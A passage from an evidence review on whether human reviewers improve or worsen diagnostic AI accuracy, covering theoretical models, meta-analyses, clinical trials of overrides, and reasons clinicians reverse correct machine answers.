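Bahrami and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally Interacting Minds*, studied this with pairs of people who judged which of two brief displays contained a target with slightly higher contrast. When the two disagreed, they talked and made a joint decision. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, which here means how sharply their answers depend on the actual difference in contrast (a different meaning from the sensitivity of a medical test). In the model that fitted the results best, each person communicates how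 strong the evidence seems relative to their own uncertainty, and the pair goes with the sum. The pair's sensitivity is then

(s1 + s2)/√2.

The √2 appears because adding two independent judgements also adds their noise, and when both are equally noisy, the combined noise is √2 times that of either one. The pair beats its better member only if s1 + s2 is more than √2 times the larger of the two, so the weaker member needs more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. In the experiments, pairs with similar abilities outperformed their better member, and badly mismatched pairs did worse.

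If all diagnostic cases are equally hard and the noise follows a normal distribution, each accuracy corresponds to a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For a machine that is 95% accurate, that distance is 1.64, and 41% of it is 0.68, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%. A human below 75% would make the pair less accurate than the machine alone.

The loss is avoidable. The model gives both members' confidence the same weight, although the weaker member's confidence is worth less. If the pair instead weights each member by their sensitivity, it reaches

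√(s1² + s2²),

which is always higher than the better member's sensitivity, as long as the other has any ability at all. For a 95% machine, the two formulas give:

| Human's accuracy alone | Pair that weights confidence equally | Pair that weights it optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| 75% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| 80% | 96.1% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

The choice of weights hardly matters when the human is nearly as accurate as the machine, but at 65% human accuracy it determines whether the human helps or harms. These figures again assume independent errors and concern contrast judgements made by pairs of people, so they are a poor guide to what a particular radiologist and program would achieve.

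### Why calibrated confidence isn't enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that good confidence reports don't make combination safe without independence. Their theorem is about yes-or-no decisions in which every participant reports a calibrated probability, meaning that among the patients to whom a participant gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% have it. A fixed rule turns the reported probabilities into a decision, for example by averaging them or by following whoever is most confident.

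Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible population of cases, it is at least as accurate as the worst participant. They prove that any rule meeting this weak requirement must follow the same participant every time, with two minor exceptions: when that participant reports exactly 50%, and when another participant is completely certain.

The proof constructs populations in which the rule fails. This small example works the same way, with 34 patients and a rule that averages the two probabilities and diagnoses disease above 50%:

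| Patients | Truth | Machine's probability of disease | Human's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | Healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | Healthy | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | Ill | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% | 30% |

Both participants are calibrated. For instance, the machine gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are. Alone, the machine and the human each get 29 of the 34 patients right. The average gets only 28 right, because it is wrong about both groups of three, where exactly one participant was right. Following the more confident participant fails on the same six patients.

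Calibration describes each participant separately. When the machine reports 80%, it is right for four patients in five, but when it reports 80% and the human reports 40%, it is always wrong. This pattern can't be found in either participant's record alone. A hospital that had kept both sets of answers along with the true diagnoses could find it and diagnose all 34 patients correctly.

So the theorem shows that no fixed rule of this kind can guarantee even a modest standard in every population, not that combining a human with a machine usually fails. Peng and colleagues say that other methods can succeed if errors are independent, or if there are data on how the participants' answers and the true outcomes occur together. They think that independence can't generally be guaranteed for a human and an algorithm, so they see more promise in using such data. They name majority voting among the unreliable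 rules, and arbitration produces the same decisions as a majority vote of three, so its good results when errors are independent come from that independence.

The exception for certainty allows for a reviewer who overrides only obvious errors, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But the reviewer's certainty must be justified in the cases where they disagree with the machine. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time when they report 95% confidence may be right much less often in those cases if the machine is good.

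### Which cases the human is better at

A hospital that uses joint data needs to know what to look for in it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into kinds, such as sharp and blurred images, and give the human and the algorithm an average error for each kind. The combined error for each kind lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much weight the human's judgement gets. They ask when the combined system achieves complementarity, meaning a lower overall error than either the human or the algorithm alone.

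They prove that it is impossible in three situations:

- the human's error and the algorithm's error are each the same for every kind of case;
- one of the two is at least as good as the other on every kind;
- the human's judgement always gets the same weight.

Let H and A be the average errors of the human and the algorithm, with A no larger than H. For each kind of case, let h and a be their errors and w the weight on the human. Complementarity then requires

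(H − A) × average of w < covariance of w with (a − h).

The left side is the price of listening to someone who is worse on average. The covariance on the right is large if the human gets more weight where the algorithm is relatively weak. Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which a doctor grades the severity of a disease and is off by 0.75 grades on average, while the algorithm is off by 0.50. There are two equally common kinds of patient:

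| | Doctor's error (kind 1, kind 2) | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the wrong places | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Weight in the right places | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Larger differences in skill | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Both worse on kind 1 | 1.48, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

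The first system is less accurate than either the doctor or the algorithm alone. The second gives more weight to whichever is more accurate on each kind of patient, but it still loses narrowly to the algorithm because its covariance is 0.10, below the 0.125 needed to match it. In the third and fourth, the covariance rises to 0.175, and the combination wins. The fourth row also shows that a combination can improve accuracy even when errors are correlated. The doctor and the algorithm are both less accurate on the first kind of patient, but the doctor is almost perfect on the second and the algorithm isn't.

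These results assume that the combined error for each kind of case lies between the human's and the algorithm's. A vote among three independent readers can violate that assumption, because it can be more accurate than any of them, even within one kind. The results are therefore consistent with the arbitration calculation, in which a 95% machine gained from two humans who were worse than it on every kind of case. If the kinds are so narrow that each contains a single case, the second impossibility result implies only that a human who is never right when the machine is wrong can't improve on it, which is true under any voting scheme.

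Donahue and colleagues also prove that complementarity can't reduce the error for every kind of patient compared with the human alone. In the third row, the average error for the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the combined system. If the kinds correspond to groups such as ethnic minorities, a hospital might reasonably reject a system that is more accurate overall.

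### Advice or an independent reading

The rule also covers whether the human sees the machine's answer before or after deciding. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared their tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the machine's advice and makes the final decision. They reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and lesions found during colonoscopy, and the rest included deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and criminal rearrest.

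The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. The smallest gain, for beer reviews, is too small to mean much.

The disputed cases explain the difference. A human working alone disagreed with the machine on about a third of cases. Disputes that the machine got right made up 21% of all cases, and disputes it got wrong made up 13%.

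| | Person who has seen the advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the machine when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejects the machine's answer when it is wrong | 80% | 47% |
| Right across all disputes (from the rounded figures) | about 52% | about 62% |

People who had seen the advice mostly kept their first opinion, which protected them from the machine's mistakes but also meant they ignored most of its good advice. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier opinion to defend, rejected fewer of the machine's wrong answers, presumably because they often made the same mistakes on the cases the machine got wrong. They were still more accurate overall because the machine was right in most disputes.

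The machine was right in 21 of every 34 disputes, or about 62%, the same as the tie-breakers. By the condition for arbitration, the average tie-breaker therefore made the system neither more nor less accurate than keeping the machine's answer. The people with advice were right in about 52% of disputes, which left the system's accuracy roughly 3.5 points below the machine's. These figures are averages over very different tasks, with machine accuracies from 52% to 87%, and they combine real gains in some datasets with losses in others.

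The figures also show how far the readers were from independence. Tie-breakers rejected 47% of the machine's wrong answers and 29% of its right ones, a ratio of about 1.6. An independent tie-breaker who was right only 70% of the time would have a ratio of 2.3, and Dolgikh's expert, who is right 90% of the time, would have a ratio of 9.

There are some reasons for caution about the comparison. The researchers assembled the tree afterwards by pairing the decisions of people who had worked alone, rather than running it. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the 34% and 80% rest partly on inference about how many would have changed their minds. The tree also needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, whereas advice doesn't require one.

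The tree also works badly if the humans have little skill. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, and the machine 87%. The independence formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, far below the machine's. Participants who saw the machine's answer and its accuracy beat the tree by 6 points, because deferring to the machine worked better than asking another person who was nearly guessing, as the tree does.

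Berger and colleagues found that the choice of tie-breaker made a large difference. They sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without advice, using the studies where the same people had worked both with and without it. When the tie-breaker came from the top third, the tree beat advice by 17 points for first readers in the bottom third, 9.7 points for the middle third and 5.6 points for the top third. When the tie-breaker came from the bottom third, the tree was 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. These results support Dolgikh's decision to have the most accurate person settle disputes, although they compare the tree with advice and not with the machine alone.

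## Studies that compare the machine alone with the machine plus a human

In experiments, people who could override a more accurate machine have on average made its results worse, though in principle they could improve them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision. The evidence is therefore mostly about universal overrides, and little of it covers arbitration or deferral.

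### Pooled results

The experiments used different scoring methods, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted 370 results to a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, with a correction for small samples. If a test's standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.5 means that one group's average score was five points lower than the other's.

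| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of human and machine | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The overall loss of 0.23 averages two opposite results. Where people were better than the machine, the combination beat both. Where the machine was better, the combination beat people working alone by 0.74 but fell short of the machine by 0.54. That 0.54 is the best pooled estimate of how much human review lowers performance compared with using the machine alone.

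Part of that loss may be an artefact. In each experiment, the higher of the human and machine scores is probably partly due to luck, so using it as the baseline makes the combination look worse than it is. But the same bias applies in experiments where people were more accurate than the machine, and there the combination still beat the baseline.

One experiment tested different tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine of the same accuracy. The machine was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the machine, four points below the machine alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the machine, 17 points above the machine alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes per 100 birds.

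Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but accuracy totals can't confirm it. They also found that showing people an explanation or the machine's confidence made no significant difference on average.

An average over such varied experiments is a poor guide to any one hospital. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online, and nearly all of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

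The loss has reappeared with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone, or 0.20 below when outlying experiments were removed. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

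Only 171 of the 1,955 results in that analysis include a test of the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, can't show whether adding a person to the AI helped or harmed performance.

Reviews limited to health care report similar results. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. The meta-analysis also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most studies reported benefits from teaming, usually on short-term measures, but that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently.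 A team that does better than the clinician alone may still do worse than the machine alone.

### Studies that counted overrides

Accuracy totals can reveal a loss, but it takes a record of individual overrides to tell whether reviewers caught too few errors or reversed too many correct answers. The seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed contain such records, with the clinicians and the machine judging the same cases. Their counts give these rates:

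| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | After review | Catch rate | False reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 29% | 17% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 49% | 16% |
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 66% | 20% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 39% | 10% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 86% | 11% |
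| Ulcerative colitis activity | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 63% | 10% |
| Colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 42% | 5% |

Human review lowered accuracy in all four studies where the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and raised it in all three where the machine was less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split.

The losses had different causes. Clinicians reading heart tracings caught few of the machine's errors, mainly because their own first diagnosis was also wrong in two thirds of the cases the machine got wrong. With knee scans, the loss came from reversing the machine's correct answers. For small-bowel inflammation, 339 corrections were slightly outnumbered by 360 such reversals.

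A serious weakness in this evidence, however, is that all four losses involved simulated machines. Clinicians improved on the only two real programs, those for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. A simulated machine's mistakes may not resemble a real program's, so the catch rates could be too high or too low.

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fills some of that gap because it used a real program that was more accurate than the radiologists in the study. Eight practising radiologists decided whether prostate MRI scans showed clinically significant cancer, with biopsy results as the reference standard. The radiologists and the program worked from the same three types of image.

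In the first round, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases alone and then saw the program's answer. The radiologists' average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%. The program's accuracy was 69.3%, but the remaining gap could be due to chance. When the program disagreed with them, radiologists changed their diagnosis only about a fifth of the time.

At least 30 days later, the same radiologists learned how they and the program had scored. They then read 100 cases, half of them repeats, with the program's answer visible from the start. The program was right in 76.0% of these cases and the radiologists in 69.6%, a statistically significant difference.

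Radiologists overrode the program in 21.6% of cases, and 35.3% of those overrides were right. Per 100 cases, they corrected about 7.6 of the program's 24 mistakes (a catch rate of 32%) and reversed about 14 of its 76 correct answers (a false reversal rate of 18%). The ratio of the two rates was 1.7, but breaking even required 3.2. These figures reproduce the gap of 6.4 points. They also imply that about 79% of the program's answers that radiologists accepted were right, so the 87.3% that Chen and colleagues report looks like an error.

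Sensitivity fell from 87.5% for the program alone to 83.2% after human review, and specificity fell from 70.6% to 63.2%, so the combined system still performed worse even if missed cancers are given more weight. The drop in sensitivity, taken alone, could be due to chance.

A majority vote of all eight assisted radiologists did better than the average individual, as expected when readers make different mistakes. The vote reached 73.3% in the first round, four percentage points above the program, and 75.0% in the second, one point below it. Few hospitals could spare eight radiologists for each scan.

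The program's training and test cases came from the same public collection, which gave it an advantage. It could make more mistakes at a hospital with different scanners or patients, and radiologists there would then have more to correct.

### Small polyps in the colon

Endoscopists usually remove small polyps during a colonoscopy and send them to a laboratory. If they could reliably tell by eye which ones are adenomas, the kind that can become cancerous, they could leave harmless polyps in place and skip some laboratory tests. Several companies sell programs that make this judgement from live video.

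*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues, 2024) reports a Montreal trial that randomly assigned 467 patients to diagnosis by an AI program alone or by an endoscopist who had seen the program's answer. Pathology was the reference standard. The trial's conference abstract, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence versus AI Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (2024), adds the sensitivity and specificity.

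| | Program alone | Endoscopist with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 238 | 229 |
| Polyps | 158 | 179 |
| Accuracy | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Sensitivity for adenomas | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Specificity for adenomas | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| Follow-up interval agrees with pathology | 91.5% | 82.1% |

The accuracy gap is weak evidence that the endoscopists did harm. With so few polyps, the true difference could be anywhere from 4 points in the endoscopists' favour to 14 points in the program's, by a rough calculation. Sensitivity and specificity were also almost the same in both groups. The predictive values in the abstract imply that about 71% of the polyps in the program's group were adenomas, compared with 61% in the endoscopists' group. Diagnosis in both groups was more accurate for adenomas than for harmless polyps, so the larger share of adenomas alone would give the program about two extra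 points.

The result for follow-up intervals is statistically stronger. The interval is the time until a patient's next colonoscopy, which depends on the number and type of polyps found. Douglas Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, argues that this result is an artefact. The endoscopists could diagnose a sessile serrated lesion, a flat kind of polyp that can also become cancerous, while the program never made that diagnosis. He says nobody can accurately tell these lesions from harmless polyps by eye when they are this small. Endoscopists who guessed at them set intervals that were too short 16.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the program.

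Rex's explanation is convincing, but the mistakes are still real. An endoscopist who makes the final decision in ordinary practice can make the same guess, and the patient then has an unnecessary early colonoscopy. Rex's objection matters more for the remedy, because a hospital could stop endoscopists from giving that one answer and keep their review of everything else.

The trial compared totals between different groups of patients, so it can't show which of the program's answers the endoscopists rejected. But it is unusual because it randomly assigned some patients to the program with no human reviewer.

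In Como, Italy, endoscopists improved on a program with very low specificity. *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* reports on 11 endoscopists who saw the program's classification of each small polyp before giving their own. The program correctly classified 97.0% of the adenomas (its sensitivity) but only 38.1% of the other polyps (its specificity). When the endoscopists decided, sensitivity fell to 94.8% and specificity rose to 58.9%.

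The study reports accuracy of 80.5% for the program alone and 83.0% with the endoscopist, which probably understates the improvement. The program's figure covers the polyps on which it gave a definite answer, the endoscopists' figure covers the polyps they diagnosed with high confidence, and the two sets contain different proportions of adenomas. If adenomas made up 65% of each set, as they did among all the polyps with a laboratory result, the accuracy formula would give 76.3% for the program and 82.2% with the endoscopist.

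The endoscopists had more information than the program. It analysed ordinary white light, but they could switch to blue light after seeing its answer, and they knew where in the colon the polyp was. They also had many errors to correct, because the program misclassified more than six in ten non-adenomas as adenomas. That rate was high partly because the study excluded the tiniest rectal polyps that were obviously harmless. Expertise also mattered, since accuracy with the program was 85.8% for specialists in this kind of diagnosis and 80.1% for the others. The study reports totals, not how many times the endoscopists overrode the program.

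### Doctors and language models

Trials of language models have mostly used written cases. A 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, lists three studies that tested doctors alone, doctors with a model and the model alone. The best known, from 2024, gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

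A newer trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), used a more collaborative design. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own in one version and afterwards in the other. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports a much smaller comparison, with five cases scored in points.

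The last column below shows how much of the model's advantage over unaided doctors the assisted doctors gained.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Right diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 cases (PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Management decisions, 5 cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
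| Diagnosis, AI's opinion second | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| Diagnosis, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, 5 cases | 29.0 points | 33.6 points | 33.8 points | 96% |

The assisted doctors never beat the model, though in the last four rows the difference was small enough that chance or the small number of cases could explain it. The gap in *From Tool to Teammate* was five to eight points, so the lack of statistical significance is poor evidence that the doctors were as accurate as the AI.

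These studies all compare totals, and the 16-point gap in the 2024 trial is especially hard to interpret as a failure of review. The doctors had to question GPT-4 themselves, so some may never have seen the answer the model gave when tested alone, and they couldn't have wrongly rejected an answer they didn't see. Barney's *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses*, an account from one of the hospitals involved, reports that the researchers thought doctors would benefit from training in writing prompts and expected the model to do less well in real practice.

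The written cases give the model another advantage. Somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them out, so the doctor and the model have the same information. This makes the comparison a fair test of reasoning, but it leaves little chance for a "broken leg", a decisive fact that only the doctor knows. A doctor at the bedside might notice that the patient is confused or that the list of medicines is out of date.

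Doctors can contribute without overriding the model. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* (Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports that physician input improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases. This shows that doctors have something to add, but it concerns what they can give the model, not whether they should be able to reject its answer.

In the management trial, assisted doctors scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone. This is only weak evidence for human review, because GPT-4 scored just 43.7% and so was not very hard to match. The *Nature Medicine* comment also lists later experiments in which o1, a newer OpenAI model, scored 89% on management reasoning and physicians scored 34%. Those experiments didn't test physicians working with o1, so they don't show whether assisted physicians would have matched it.

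That omission is common. Five of the eight studies in the comment's table, including all four from 2026, lack a group of doctors assisted by AI. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a *JAMA* essay in August 2026 raised the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. Studies without a group of assisted doctors can't test that possibility.

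### Panels in breast screening

Breast screening provides direct records of people rejecting a machine's findings in real programmes or on real screening images. For 1,000 flags of each kind, the recall and cancer rates given earlier for ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial, work out as follows:

| Source of the flag | Women recalled | Cancers found | Women dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 46 | about 10 | 954 |
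| One radiologist only | 142 | about 5 | 858 |

Flags from the machine led to about twice as many cancers being found from a third as many recalls. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the panel could have trusted the machine more. It would take years of follow-up, not just recall figures, to learn whether the 954 dismissed women included several with cancer or almost none.

Warren and colleagues had such follow-up in their London study. Among women the machine flagged for recall but the arbiters did not recall, about 3.9% had cancer. That is slightly higher than the 3.4% among women the Swedish panel recalled after a flag from one radiologist. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the London count includes cancers that may have been invisible at the time and others for which the machine had marked the wrong place.

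The London arbiters clearly improved accuracy, since their dismissals added a net 2,214 correct decisions. But the machine was acting as a second reader, with arbiters reviewing cases after it. A hospital using the machine alone would probably choose a stricter cutoff, so the fairest baseline is the machine at that cutoff, tested on the same women.

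## Why reviewers reverse correct answers and miss wrong ones

A reviewer who overrides a machine has usually read the case differently and stuck to that reading after seeing the machine's answer. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, the false reversal rate f is the share of the machine's correct answers that the reviewer would have got wrong alone, multiplied by how often the reviewer sticks to their own view in those cases. The catch rate h is the share of the machine's wrong answers that the reviewer would have got right alone, multiplied in the same way. These definitions leave out reviewers who first agree with the machine and then change their minds.

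A better machine changes the first part of each product. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 200 of 1,000 patients when working alone and keeps their own answer in half of all disagreements with the machine. The hospital then buys a better machine, whose remaining mistakes are mostly on cases that the doctor also finds hard:

| Per 1,000 patients | Older machine | Newer machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 200 | 50 |
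| Both wrong | 120 | 40 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 80 | 160 |
| Only the machine wrong | 80 | 10 |
| False reversal rate (f) | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Catch rate (h) | 20% | 10% |
| Net change from review | 0 | −75 |

The doctor behaves exactly as before, but f has gone up and h has halved. The newer machine is right in 160 of the 200 cases the doctor gets wrong, so the doctor is now wrong in most disagreements. The catch rate could rise instead if the newer machine's few mistakes were so absurd that any doctor would spot them.

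The doctor might also come to trust the better machine more. If they stuck to their own view in only a tenth of disagreements, the loss would shrink from 75 correct diagnoses to 15. But trusting the machine more in all disagreements alike can't turn the loss into a gain, because it cuts corrections and reversals in the same proportion. The doctor has to stick to their own view in the right disagreements, and the people in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis were only somewhat more likely to do so when the machine was wrong than when it was right.

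### The chest X-ray experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how experts weigh a machine's prediction. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with a program's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The program was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use the patients' histories. For each possible finding, radiologists reported a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

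The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists read different patients under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so they would forget the earlier reading. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the program's predictions and then again with them. The last two versions show how a radiologist's opinion of a patient changes when the prediction is available.

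Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. The program matched this standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the finding than to one without it. A statistical model that combined the program's prediction with the radiologist's unaided opinion had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' opinions contained useful information that the program's predictions lacked.

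Seeing the program's prediction moved the reviewers' reported probabilities 18.3% closer to the program's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%. The prediction improved their readings when the program gave a very low probability that anything was wrong, though even in those cases the program did better alone. It made their readings worse when the program's probability was in the middle of the range.

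A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would use Bayes' rule:

final odds = own odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the program's prediction is among patients with the disease than among healthy patients *who look the same to the radiologist*. Agarwal and colleagues tested for departures from this rule by fitting

final odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^b,

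where a perfect reasoner has b = d = 1. The version that fitted best had d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so radiologists gave their own evidence nearly full weight and the program's about a quarter. It also calculated the likelihood ratio as if the radiologist's evidence and the program's were independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

#### Too little weight

Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist thinks one of them has a 20% chance of being ill, which is odds of 1 to 4. The program reports a 90% chance. To keep the second mistake out of the example, suppose also that the program's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. The program's likelihood ratio is then 9, so the correct final odds are 9 to 4, or a 69% chance that the patient is ill.

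With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at a probability of 34% and overrides the program. Among patients like this one, 69% of those overrides would be wrong. A perfect reasoner with the same first impression would accept the program's finding once it reported more than 80%, but this radiologist would need it to report about 99%. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers capped all probabilities at 95% when fitting the model.

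Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist whose only mistake is underweighting the machine's prediction still decides better with the prediction than without it. But they don't compare that radiologist with the machine working alone, and underweighting directly causes radiologists to reverse the machine's correct answers.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose that only 20% of patients have the disease. The radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The program reports 40%. Taken by itself, that report suggests disease, because 40% is twice the usual rate and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence raises the estimate from 50% to 73%.

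But the program's report was based on the same shadow. Suppose that, among patients with a shadow like this, the program reports about 40% for one in five of those who are ill and two in five of those who are healthy. For this radiologist, the report is then evidence against disease, with a likelihood ratio of one half, and the correct probability of disease is 33%. The radiologist has moved in the wrong direction and reversed an answer that was probably correct.

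In this example the two mistakes partly cancel out. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice but gives the prediction only the estimated weight of 0.26 ends up at 56%, which is closer to the truth than 73%. So telling radiologists to trust the program more without teaching them what its prediction already includes could make some of their readings worse.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the unaided readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the prediction as independent, and then looked at how the program's help had actually changed the average error:

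| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

These changes, weighted by their shares, add up to roughly zero, so radiologists could take a good program into account and, on average, gain nothing from it. About half of them (48%) did improve with the program's help.

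### Distrust and overconfidence

One possible cause of underweighting is algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews experiments in which people kept preferring human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. People became more willing to use an algorithm if they had some control over its output, and would knowingly give up accuracy to get that control. Letting doctors override a machine may therefore make them more willing to use it, but it also lets them reverse its correct answers.

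Radiologists describe something similar in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. In it, 50.8% said they trusted a program for detecting bleeding in the brain when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A program that people believe only when it agrees with them can't correct their mistakes. Ignoring the program is a bias only if it deserves more trust than it gets, and some of this distrust may be reasonable, because only 18.5% thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

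Overconfidence is another possible cause. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners looking for disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The examiners disregarded correct advice from the machine in nearly 16% of cases. In 9% of all changed decisions, they abandoned a correct answer that the machine had also given. Experienced examiners switched to wrong answers more often than the others, and they stayed more confident whether the machine was right or wrong.

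Experts may also trust a rule of thumb that fails on unusual patients. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. A diagnostic program gave every severe case a high probability of severe disease. The cardiologists made most of their mistakes in "low-gradient" cases, where the pressure difference across the valve looks too small for severe disease. Those mistakes persisted even when the program had indicated the right diagnosis.

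Yet people also reject correct advice when they are unsure. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees look for bleeding on 50 head scans. They read every case three times in separate sessions, once without advice, once with the machine's answer, and once with the answer plus marks on the image. Rejecting correct advice was associated with high uncertainty and hurt accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. The marks reduced this under-reliance, especially for difficult cases with bleeding, perhaps because they gave readers something specific to check.

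An accurate machine gives reviewers far more right answers to reject than wrong ones to accept, so that ranking doesn't show that over-reliance is a minor problem in general.

### Accepting wrong answers

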